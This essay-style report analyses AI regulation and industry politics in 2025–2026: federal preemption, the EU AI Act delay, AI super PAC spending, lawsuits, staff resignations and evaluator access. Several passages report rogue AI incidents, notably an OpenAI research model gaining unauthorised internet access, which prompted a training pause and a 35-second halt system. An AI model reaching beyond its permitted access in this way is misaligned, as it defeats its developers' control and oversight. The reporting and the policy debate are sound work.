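Several AI companies and investors have asked Congress for preemption, a federal rule that stops states from making or enforcing their own laws on a subject. In May 2025 the House of Representatives included a ten-year bar on state AI laws in President Trump's tax and spending bill. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas tied the bar to federal broadband money, so states could keep their AI laws only if they gave up some funding. Supporters said fifty sets of rules would slow American companies in their race with China.

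Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected to the proposed bar on state AI laws. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wanted to keep her state's law against AI imitations of musicians' voices and worried about children's safety online. A compromise that would have shortened the bar to five years collapsed within two days. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the bar from the bill.

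Opposition was weaker than the margin suggests, since Cruz himself voted with the 99 once he knew he had lost. But a Congress afraid to upset AI investors would probably not have voted this way. AI spending was providing a large share of economic growth, a business-friendly party controlled both chambers, and the industry was asking for relief from regulation, which would have cost the Treasury nothing. In December, Republican leaders also failed to get preemption into the annual defence bill.

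Trump then acted alone. In his order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and withhold some leftover broadband money from the states that had them, and told other agencies to consider similar conditions on their grants. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so the order relies on lawsuits and funding conditions.

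Trump gave the risk of losing investment as a reason for his executive order to block state AI regulations. "We have the big investment coming," he told reporters, but if companies needed approval from fifty states, "you can forget it" (ClickOrlando, *Trump signs executive order to block state AI regulations*, 2025). In the order, he credited his earlier deregulation with trillions of dollars of investment.

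One clause of Trump's order is hard to square with that argument. He told his advisers to draft a law that would override state AI rules but leave alone state laws on data-centre infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. Laws that stop construction reduce investment most directly, yet the order spared most of the state laws that affect how much companies build and targeted rules on models, which have little effect on it. The exception is probably there because governors of both parties wanted to keep control over data centres.

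### Fifty sets of rules and one rival

The industry's complaint about differing state laws is partly valid. A company can satisfy two reporting deadlines by meeting the shorter one, but it cannot comply with contradictory laws. If one state required an AI hiring tool to correct for unequal results between groups and another forbade this, a company would have to sell two versions or leave one of the states. Legal fees are also harder for a start-up to afford than for Microsoft, as Trump mentioned in his order.

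These problems are much smaller for laws on frontier models. New York copied California, and the main duties in both states' laws apply to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Neither law requires approval before a release, so no developer needed even one approval, let alone fifty. Most of the 1,200 state laws that David Sacks cited must have been proposals, because the National Conference of State Legislatures counted only about 100 AI measures that states adopted in the first half of 2025. Many of those dealt with matters such as faked pornography or the state's own use of AI.

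The argument about China is more serious. Its supporters think that whoever leads in AI will gain a lasting military and economic advantage, so even a rule that eliminated no jobs could be a mistake if it delayed American developers by six months. Trump also said that Chinese companies had a single place to go for government approval. That is roughly right, but the approval is compulsory and stricter than anything an American state requires. Since 2023, companies in China have had to register generative AI services that could influence public opinion, and pass a security assessment, before offering them to the public.

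The argument counts more against a rule the longer that rule delays a release. Publishing a safety plan takes staff time but need not delay a launch. An outside test before release might take weeks, and a government veto might block a release indefinitely, so the argument has real weight against those. The administration does not seem to have treated the lead over China as an overriding concern. Three days before Trump signed the order, he said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 chip to Chinese customers. Those sales would probably narrow the American lead more than SB 53 could.

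### The federal bills and court cases of 2026

In 2026 some members of Congress proposed a national safety rule in exchange for preempting state AI laws. On 4 June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. The bill would have required large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and barred states from making or enforcing laws on AI model development for three years (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would also have faced audits every six months.

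House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and labour unions and consumer groups also opposed it. A safety group told Roll Call, for *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. So in this episode, the resistance to a federal rule came mostly from outside critics, who thought it wasn't worth losing state laws for.

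By September senators were negotiating a stronger bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would legally require AI companies to take reasonable steps to avoid harming people, known as a duty of care. It would also let the federal government block the release of a model it considered unsafe, a power SB 1047 would not have given California in that form. The draft would again override state AI laws. It had not become law by early December.

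Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, attribute the change in mood to a run of incidents with rogue AI systems and the backlash that followed. In their view, preempting state laws without a federal standard to replace them had become untenable. These frightening incidents seem to have moved Congress further than two years of argument about thresholds. Culpepper's theory would predict this, since the incidents drew public attention to a subject that had received little.

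In October, AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, so that they could slow development together. The administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep smaller rivals out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The suspicion is reasonable, because a joint slowdown would protect the companies already ahead. But the administration also had its own reasons for wanting AI to move fast. If officials were simply deferring to investors, they should have been more sympathetic to a request from the companies that do the investing.

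The courts have not ruled consistently on the industry's challenges. xAI got its pause in Colorado, but another federal judge refused to block a California law that makes developers disclose what data they train on. xAI appealed, and California was defending the law before the Ninth Circuit appeals court in the summer of 2026 (Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*). The state based its argument on the public's interest in transparency. The possibility that a law might reduce investment is not, by itself, a constitutional ground for striking it down, so structural power influences judges much less than governors.

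### Europe postpones part of its law

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, is the most extensive law on AI in any large market. Its bans on a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, began in February 2025. Its rules for general-purpose models followed in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks and report incidents. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, which would be more than $10 billion for a company the size of Alphabet.

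The longest list of duties applies to high-risk uses, including recruitment, credit and policing, and was due to take effect in August 2026. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, among them Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission publicly refused, but in November it proposed a delay. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates. The rules for high-risk uses moved to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

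The Commission's main official reason was that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were not ready. It also wanted to make Europe more competitive, and expected the wider package of digital reforms to save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. This aim drew on a 2024 report in which Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, warned that Europe was falling far behind the United States in technology and investment. The Trump administration was also pressing Europe to loosen its digital rules, and had threatened tariffs.

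So European officials were worried about investment, but, as in Maine, mostly about investment they had never received. The delay also didn't apply to the rules that matter most to AI safety advocates, the duties on general-purpose models, which started on time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the voluntary code that explains how to meet those duties, while Meta refused. Meta had already kept some of its models that handle images out of Europe in 2024, citing unpredictable regulation. That was a partial withdrawal from a large market, but Meta kept its social networks and advertising business there, and none of the other large developers left.

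### What the election money bought

American companies and investors spent money on politics rather than rely on governments' fear of losing them. OpenAI, Anthropic and a few executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Some of the money went to groups that can hide their donors. Much of the rest went to super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

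The money came from two opposed camps. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with pledges of around $100 million. Its biggest donors included the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the group's aim as blocking state AI rules and punishing the legislators who push them. Public First, which Anthropic backs, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave to an associated nonprofit on condition that it did not spend the money on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First himself, though.

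Super PACs from both camps spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats (Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Leading the Future had spent $28.4 million by mid-October, so its opponents probably spent more than half of the total.

| Race | Spending by AI committees | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th district, Democratic primary | Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores; Public First spent about $15 million for him | Bores came second to Micah Lasher |
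| South Carolina, Senate | Committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican | Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat |
| Other general elections | Leading the Future spent most of its remaining general-election money on safe seats | The favourites won |

Leading the Future set out to punish a sponsor of the RAISE Act in the New York primary, and he lost. But the winner, Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, and Hashim and Irwin report that he later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, so the sponsor's loss was not a defeat for his policy. The committee's campaign may still have deterred state legislators elsewhere from backing a bill that could attract $8 million of hostile advertising.

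The AI industry did worse in South Carolina, where Andrews made its support a burden for her opponent by calling her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans whom either camp supported in close races also lost, though many would have lost anyway in a year when Democrats won both chambers of Congress. The committees' overall records look better because they include safe seats. White (2026) explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that a committee can earn both gratitude and an impressive success rate by giving small sums to many candidates who are certain to win. The cryptocurrency industry used this tactic first. In competitive races, most of the two industries' money went to candidates who lost.

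The committees had evidently noticed the public mood before the vote. Sledge found from federal records that by late October only 5% of AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future reported no new donations for the third quarter, and Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI's staff protested. Leading the Future even gave $200,000 in support to Nathaniel Moran, a Republican who had co-sponsored a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

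### Why would a feared industry need to spend?

Fred Block's theory implies that officials protect AI investment without prompting. That would make the campaign spending a waste of money, but there are several better explanations for it.

The biggest political donors were not the biggest investors in buildings. Andreessen Horowitz owns shares in start-ups, and OpenAI rents most of its computing from others. A governor who displeases a venture capital firm does not lose a construction project. Such donors can point to the growth that Amazon and Alphabet provide but cannot threaten to withhold it, so they have to buy influence through ordinary political donations.

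Structural power also does little to settle the details of a law. It may stop a government from doing something that would obviously wreck the industry, but fear of a recession doesn't help a legislator decide whether developers should report incidents within 72 hours or 15 days. Companies have to send someone to argue about those details, and they disagree among themselves. Much of the money in New York went on a fight between people connected to OpenAI and people connected to Anthropic, and a theory about the power of business as a whole can't be used to predict which side would win.

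Finally, $180 million is not much money for this industry. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend that much on capital projects about every two hours. The political spending would pay for itself if it made a rule that would cost the industry $18 billion one percentage point less likely, so even a company that was confident of winning might reasonably spend the money to guard against a loss.

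The spending is therefore poor evidence that the industry is weak, but it counts against the strongest version of the claim that critics have already lost. Donors would hardly have started a $100 million campaign to stop officials from regulating AI if they had thought those officials were already too afraid of a recession to try.

### What the laws cost next to the buildings

There are few reliable estimates of what companies spend to comply with SB 53 and the RAISE Act, so the figures here are a deliberately high guess. If each of five large developers employed 100 extra people at $500,000 a year and spent another $50 million a year on outside testing and computing, each would spend $100 million a year, and the five together $500 million. The table compares that total with the $730 billion that the four biggest companies plan to invest in 2026.

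| Cost | Amount | Share of $730 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Complying with both state laws, five developers | $0.5 billion | 0.07% |
| A three-month block on a new model that costs each developer a quarter of its revenue meanwhile | $5.9 billion | 0.8% |
| A 10% cut in capital expenditure | $73 billion | 10% |

The second row uses annual revenue of $19 billion for each developer, which is what OpenAI and Anthropic each had in early 2026. Blocking a new model would cost more now that both companies have grown, though customers who were waiting for it might still buy it later.

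Compliance would have to cost nearly 150 times this guess to equal a 10% cut in capital expenditure, and even that cut would lower growth by only about a tenth of a percentage point. The fines are smaller still. The largest penalty for a first violation in either state is $1 million, which Alphabet plans to spend roughly every three minutes. Officials had no good reason to think these two laws threatened investment, and both states passed them while capital spending was rising by more than half in a year.

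Their low cost also shows how little the critics won. The two provisions that could have cost companies billions would have let a state forbid a release, and neither survived. A power to block models, like the one in the Senate draft, would be a much better test of whether governments will accept real costs.

Investors may already have started to worry about such a test. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the midterms, before the new Congress had met, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). If people spend 1.5 cents less for each dollar of wealth they lose, that could cut consumer spending by up to $38 billion, or 0.12% of GDP, slightly more than the direct effect of a 10% cut in the four companies' capital expenditure. But investors were reacting to everything they expected from Democrats, including new limits on data centres and perhaps higher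 taxes, so nobody can tell how much of the fall was due to possible rules on models.

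## Have lawsuits, campaigns and dissent changed what companies do?

Lawsuits have changed some AI products without any new law. The clearest case is Character.AI, which stopped teenagers from chatting freely with its chatbots after bereaved parents sued. Public campaigns and staff protests have had less effect on what the leading companies train. OpenAI did stop training its most capable models for eleven days in autumn 2026, but only after one of its models gained access to the internet.

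### Character.AI and the parents who sued

Character.AI lets people create chatbots and talk to them as companions or fictional characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company in Florida after her 14-year-old son, who had grown attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. Other families brought similar cases. The company added warnings and a more restricted model for teenagers, but still let them chat. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss Garcia's case. In September federal regulators opened an inquiry into chatbots and children, and on 28 October two senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors.

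The next day Character.AI announced it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) attributes the decision to pressure from lawmakers and "a raft of lawsuits". The company told Fortune (2025) that regulators' questions were part of the reason.

Nobody can separate the effect of the lawsuits from that of the political pressure, because the same parents were behind much of both. Garcia, for example, had testified to the Senate in September. It is hard to believe the company would have acted without the parents' efforts, since it had let teenagers use the service for three years. The ban also cost the company fairly little, because by its own account fewer than a tenth of its users said they were under 18.

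The critics doubted that the ban would work. Garcia called the promised age checks "meaningless" unless the company explained how it would carry them out, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had hired Character.AI's founders, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. That week Kentucky brought the first state lawsuit over harm from a chatbot (Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026)). The state's attorney general argued in the complaint that the October change was not a complete ban.

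### Did the lawsuits bankrupt it?

On 12 October 2026, Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganizes or sells itself. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). But *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that, by the company's own account, the business was unsustainable even without its legal problems.

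The accounts support that. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays Koebler's figures from Adams's court declaration. In the first eight months of 2026 the company spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff, or about $9.5 million a month. Its revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month, so it was losing at least $4 million a month before legal fees. By August it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month in total, so legal fees and all other expenses together could explain only about half of the loss.

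The lawsuits may have done more damage indirectly, by scaring off investors who might otherwise have covered the losses. The lawsuits probably hastened the bankruptcy, but a company whose computing bill exceeds its revenue eventually needs a new investor.

On 2 December Character.ai announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won the auction for its platform with a bid of just over $32 million, and that Disney would pay $20 million for a licence and some legal claims (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026)). The two sums total about a twentieth of the company's $1 billion valuation in 2023. The new owner plans to keep the chatbot service running if the court approves the sale.

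The attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia asked for nine terms covering users' data in the bankruptcy sale, but the draft contract included none of them (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). A month later the company said it would not transfer the accounts or data of anyone under 18. The states' objections probably helped, although a buyer had its own reasons to avoid records that might bring more lawsuits.

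Bankruptcy also weakens private lawsuits as a way to change a company. It normally halts claims for money, and the plaintiffs have to wait with the other creditors. A buyer can usually take over the product without taking on the old debts.

### The authors' settlement

In 2024 the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other writers sued Anthropic for using pirated copies of their books to train its Claude models. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was legal under the fair use exception to copyright, but that Anthropic had broken the law by keeping more than 7 million pirated books in a central library. The company settled for $1.5 billion before a trial on damages, and another judge gave final approval in July 2026 (Claims Journal's *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (2026)).

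The settlement covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Copyright law allows damages from $750 per work up to $150,000 if the copying was wilful, or about $360 million to $72 billion for 482,000 books. A claim covering more of the pirated library could have reached hundreds of billions. Damages at the upper end would have destroyed Anthropic, so it had good reason to settle even though it had won on the main question.

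Whether $1.5 billion is a lot depends on the date. The revenue and computing figures below come from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

| Compared with | Amount | Settlement as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue in July to September 2025, when it settled | $1.4 billion | 109% |
| Money it raised from investors in September 2025 | $13 billion | 12% |
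| Its revenue in July to September 2026, when the judge gave final approval | $17.0 billion | 9% |
| Computing it rented at short notice in the same three months | $5.0 billion | 30% |
| Its signed purchase commitments and leases | $895.4 billion | 0.2% |

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement exceeded its quarterly revenue when it agreed to pay. A year later, the same amount was about eight days of its revenue. For Character.AI, it would have been nearly 24 years of revenue at the company's best monthly rate.

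The lawsuit changed less than one might expect from the size of the settlement. Anthropic had begun buying and scanning printed books in early 2024, months before the authors sued. It agreed to destroy the pirated files, but it kept its models and can still train on books it acquires lawfully. The payment gives authors some money and will discourage other companies from using pirate libraries. Writers who wanted AI companies to ask permission before training on their work did not get that.

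### Can large companies simply pay?

A fast-growing company with willing investors can pay a fine or settlement that would ruin a small one, and its lawyers can keep a case going for years. If critics rely on damages alone, they may mostly drive out weaker companies and leave more of the market to stronger ones.

Large companies do change products after lawsuits, even when they could afford to pay damages and change nothing. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT before he died, sued OpenAI. The company promised parental controls the same day and introduced them a month later. A money judgment would hardly have threatened OpenAI, which had more to fear from the publicity and from what Congress might do. Parental controls also cost little.

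Character.AI's ban and OpenAI's parental controls restrict how each company offers a model to one group of users, but neither company had to give up training a more powerful model. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that AI companies faced new lawsuits in November 2026 over loss of control of their systems. These cases are closer to AI safety advocates' concerns, but they are too recent to have changed anything.

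### A thousand signatures and a record share sale

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics led by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accused Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI despite its own warnings that such AI could escape human control, and of quietly weakening its safety pledges. They concluded, "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) fairly describes the signatories as a "rare coalition". They included the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development. More than 1,000 people signed within a week.

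The statement did not put investors off. On 10 November Anthropic (2026) planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. On the day the statement appeared, Anthropic (2026) announced a sale of 980 million at $83. The sale raised over $81 billion, about a third more than the first plan implied, and was the largest ever initial public offering (a company's first sale of shares to the public). The statement probably came too late to affect the price, because banks collect orders over the preceding days. But on the first day of trading the shares closed 17% above the offer price, while American share indexes fell to seven-month lows (Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

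The statement also made no demand that Anthropic could meet. Its signatories wanted the public to reject the company's claim to be safe, so they may have more influence on legislators, customers and possible recruits than on its managers. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a company losing allies that had helped to build it. Losing them could eventually hurt Anthropic, which has attracted staff partly through its reputation for caution, but it had led to no visible change of policy by early December.

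Buying shares won't give critics much say either. A company owned by Anthropic's founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board (Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026)). This protects managers from shareholders who want more caution as well as those who want faster profits.

### When OpenAI needed permission

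Critics did better against OpenAI in 2025, when the company needed state officials to accept a restructuring. OpenAI began as a non-profit, and in December 2024 it proposed a new structure in which the non-profit would lose control of the business. Part of a very large investment from SoftBank depended on a restructuring, but the attorneys general of California and Delaware could object under existing charity law.

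Californian charities petitioned the attorneys general to intervene. In April 2025 former employees, Nobel laureates and other critics opposed OpenAI's restructuring plan in an open letter. Two weeks later, after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI said that the non-profit would stay in control. When the officials allowed a revised plan in October, they also secured the power for a safety committee of the non-profit's board to halt the release of a model.

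This was the power that California and New York had failed to put into law, although here the company's own board chooses who holds it. OpenAI would almost certainly have gone ahead with its first plan if nobody had objected. Its need for capital strengthened the critics in this case, because investors wanted a structure that only the attorneys general could clear.

### Staff who object, leave or lose their jobs

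Employees have leverage that outside critics lack, because they know what happens in training and their rare skills make them hard to replace. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. He was back as chief executive within five days. Staff had overruled a board whose job was to put safety before profit, so their power does not always help the critics' cause.

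Smaller groups of staff have won narrower concessions. In May 2024 former employees revealed that OpenAI could cancel the shares of people who left and then criticized it. Within about a week the company had apologized and started to release them from those agreements. The protests that led Greg Brockman to withhold his second political donation in 2026 also worked quickly. In each case the company could give way with little effect on its research.

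The resignations of autumn 2026 were about the research itself. In September Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter described a surge of public attention to AI risk around that time. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI said in response that it was strengthening its controls. On 8 October the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio urged people who put safety first to leave the leading companies.

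An employee can warn the public by resigning, but then loses influence inside the company. One departure has little effect on a company with thousands of staff. If most of the cautious researchers left together, the work might slow down, or the company might replace them with people who worry less. Bengio's advice is more persuasive for employees whom managers already ignore than for those who can still stop a dangerous experiment.

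On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported that the company accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information, and that they disputed this. Korbak said the complaint was about his communication with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and that talking to METR was his job. The three feared that messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. OpenAI denied dismissing them for raising concerns.

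Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what the three sent. Either way, other employees now know that contact with an evaluator can get them dismissed. California's new AI law protects staff who report certain dangers to officials or managers, but not those who talk to a private evaluator.

### OpenAI stops for eleven days

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 because a research model had gained limited internet access, it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It has since kept its most advanced training off the live internet and built a system that can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It also now requires a safety case (a written argument, with evidence, that a model is safe enough) and a review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release.

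The incident prompted this pause. OpenAI had also paused some of its reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) for two weeks in August, before either Coxon or Robinson left. Outside critics deserve some credit for the remedy, because researchers had been recommending safety cases for AI since at least 2024, and a company in a hurry to fix a problem is likely to use existing ideas.

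The pause shows that OpenAI, one of the two leading developers, could stop and restart its most important research without any visible crisis. It could keep selling its existing models, so customers had little reason to notice. OpenAI was still privately owned, so there was no public share price from which to judge how investors felt.

Anthropic's contracts give a rough idea of what such a stop costs. Its $895.4 billion of commitments run over about two decades, or roughly $45 billion a year. Suppose a third of that pays for training the most capable models, and the chips stand idle when training stops:

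cost of idle chips = $45 billion × 1/3 × days stopped ÷ 365

Leaving the chips idle for eleven days would cost about $450 million, less than 3% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A year would cost $15 billion, or 22% of annual revenue at that quarter's rate. The actual cost should be lower, because a company can use many of the chips to serve customers instead.

The formula leaves out the customers a company loses if its rivals release better models during a pause. Over eleven days that loss is close to nothing, but over a year it could be most of the business. So OpenAI's pause is good evidence that companies can afford to stop and investigate an incident. It is much weaker evidence that they could afford the long halt some AI safety advocates want, unless every company halts together.

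### The promise Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, even if no other developer paused. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, reasoning roughly that the world would be no safer if the more careful developers stopped and the others carried on.

That argument has some force, and it was also the basis for the AI companies' failed request for an antitrust exemption. But it also lets every company wait for the others while describing itself as the careful one. Critics had relied on the 2023 promise because it would apply precisely when stopping was expensive.

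Money probably made the promise harder to keep. Anthropic raised $30 billion from investors in the same month it dropped the promise. Since then it has signed contracts that require payment whether or not it is training anything, and it now has public shareholders. OpenAI is in a similar position. In late 2025, Altman put its computing commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, though the company later gave investors a figure of around $600 billion by 2030.

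Even so, Anthropic could pay for a pause. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). That would cover more than three years of its computing commitments at the average rate, without counting revenue or proceeds from the share sale. Its legal form also requires directors to weigh the public benefit against shareholders' profits. On the day trading began, chief executive Dario Amodei said that business and political pressure would not set the pace of development (EconoTimes, *Anthropic CEO Reaffirms AI Safety Pledge as Shares Begin Nasdaq Trading*, 2026). He and the board have the money and the legal freedom to keep his word, but outsiders no longer have a written promise to hold them to.

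### Letting evaluators in

Anthropic and OpenAI both gave outside evaluators more access in the same autumn. On 15 October Anthropic said six METR staff had access similar to its own employees', and compared them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
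| Who gets in | Six METR staff, with less access for other evaluators | Four groups, each within an agreed scope |
| Can the company stop publication? | It cannot veto METR's reports | The groups publish independently |
| What it can remove or delay | Narrow redactions | Confidential information, and it can ask for delays |

Anthropic's announcement came six days after OpenAI's dismissals. That is too soon to have arranged such access from nothing, so the plan must have predated them. METR had already reviewed the risk report that Anthropic published in August. OpenAI had five weeks to reach an agreement, which it signed with the group at the centre of its dispute with Korbak. The criticism may have sped up that agreement, though talks could have begun earlier. Neither company said it was responding to protest, and both had a commercial reason to reassure customers and officials after a run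 of alarming incidents.

Using this access, METR estimated on 5 November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research explained most of the speed-up. It also found that Anthropic's August report had understated the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That concern is legitimate, but the redactions leave readers unable to check the finding.

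Unlike bank examiners, these evaluators have no public authority. They can't order a company to stop, and the company can end the arrangement.

The threat of investor lawsuits may have prompted one disclosure, since a company that sells shares to the public can be sued for hiding a serious risk. On 2 November, three days before METR published its assessment, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it might "imminently" meet its safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Eight days later it said that it had met the definition, based on what it expected from future models. That brought extra safety requirements under the policy but no duty to pause, and the share sale went ahead the following week.
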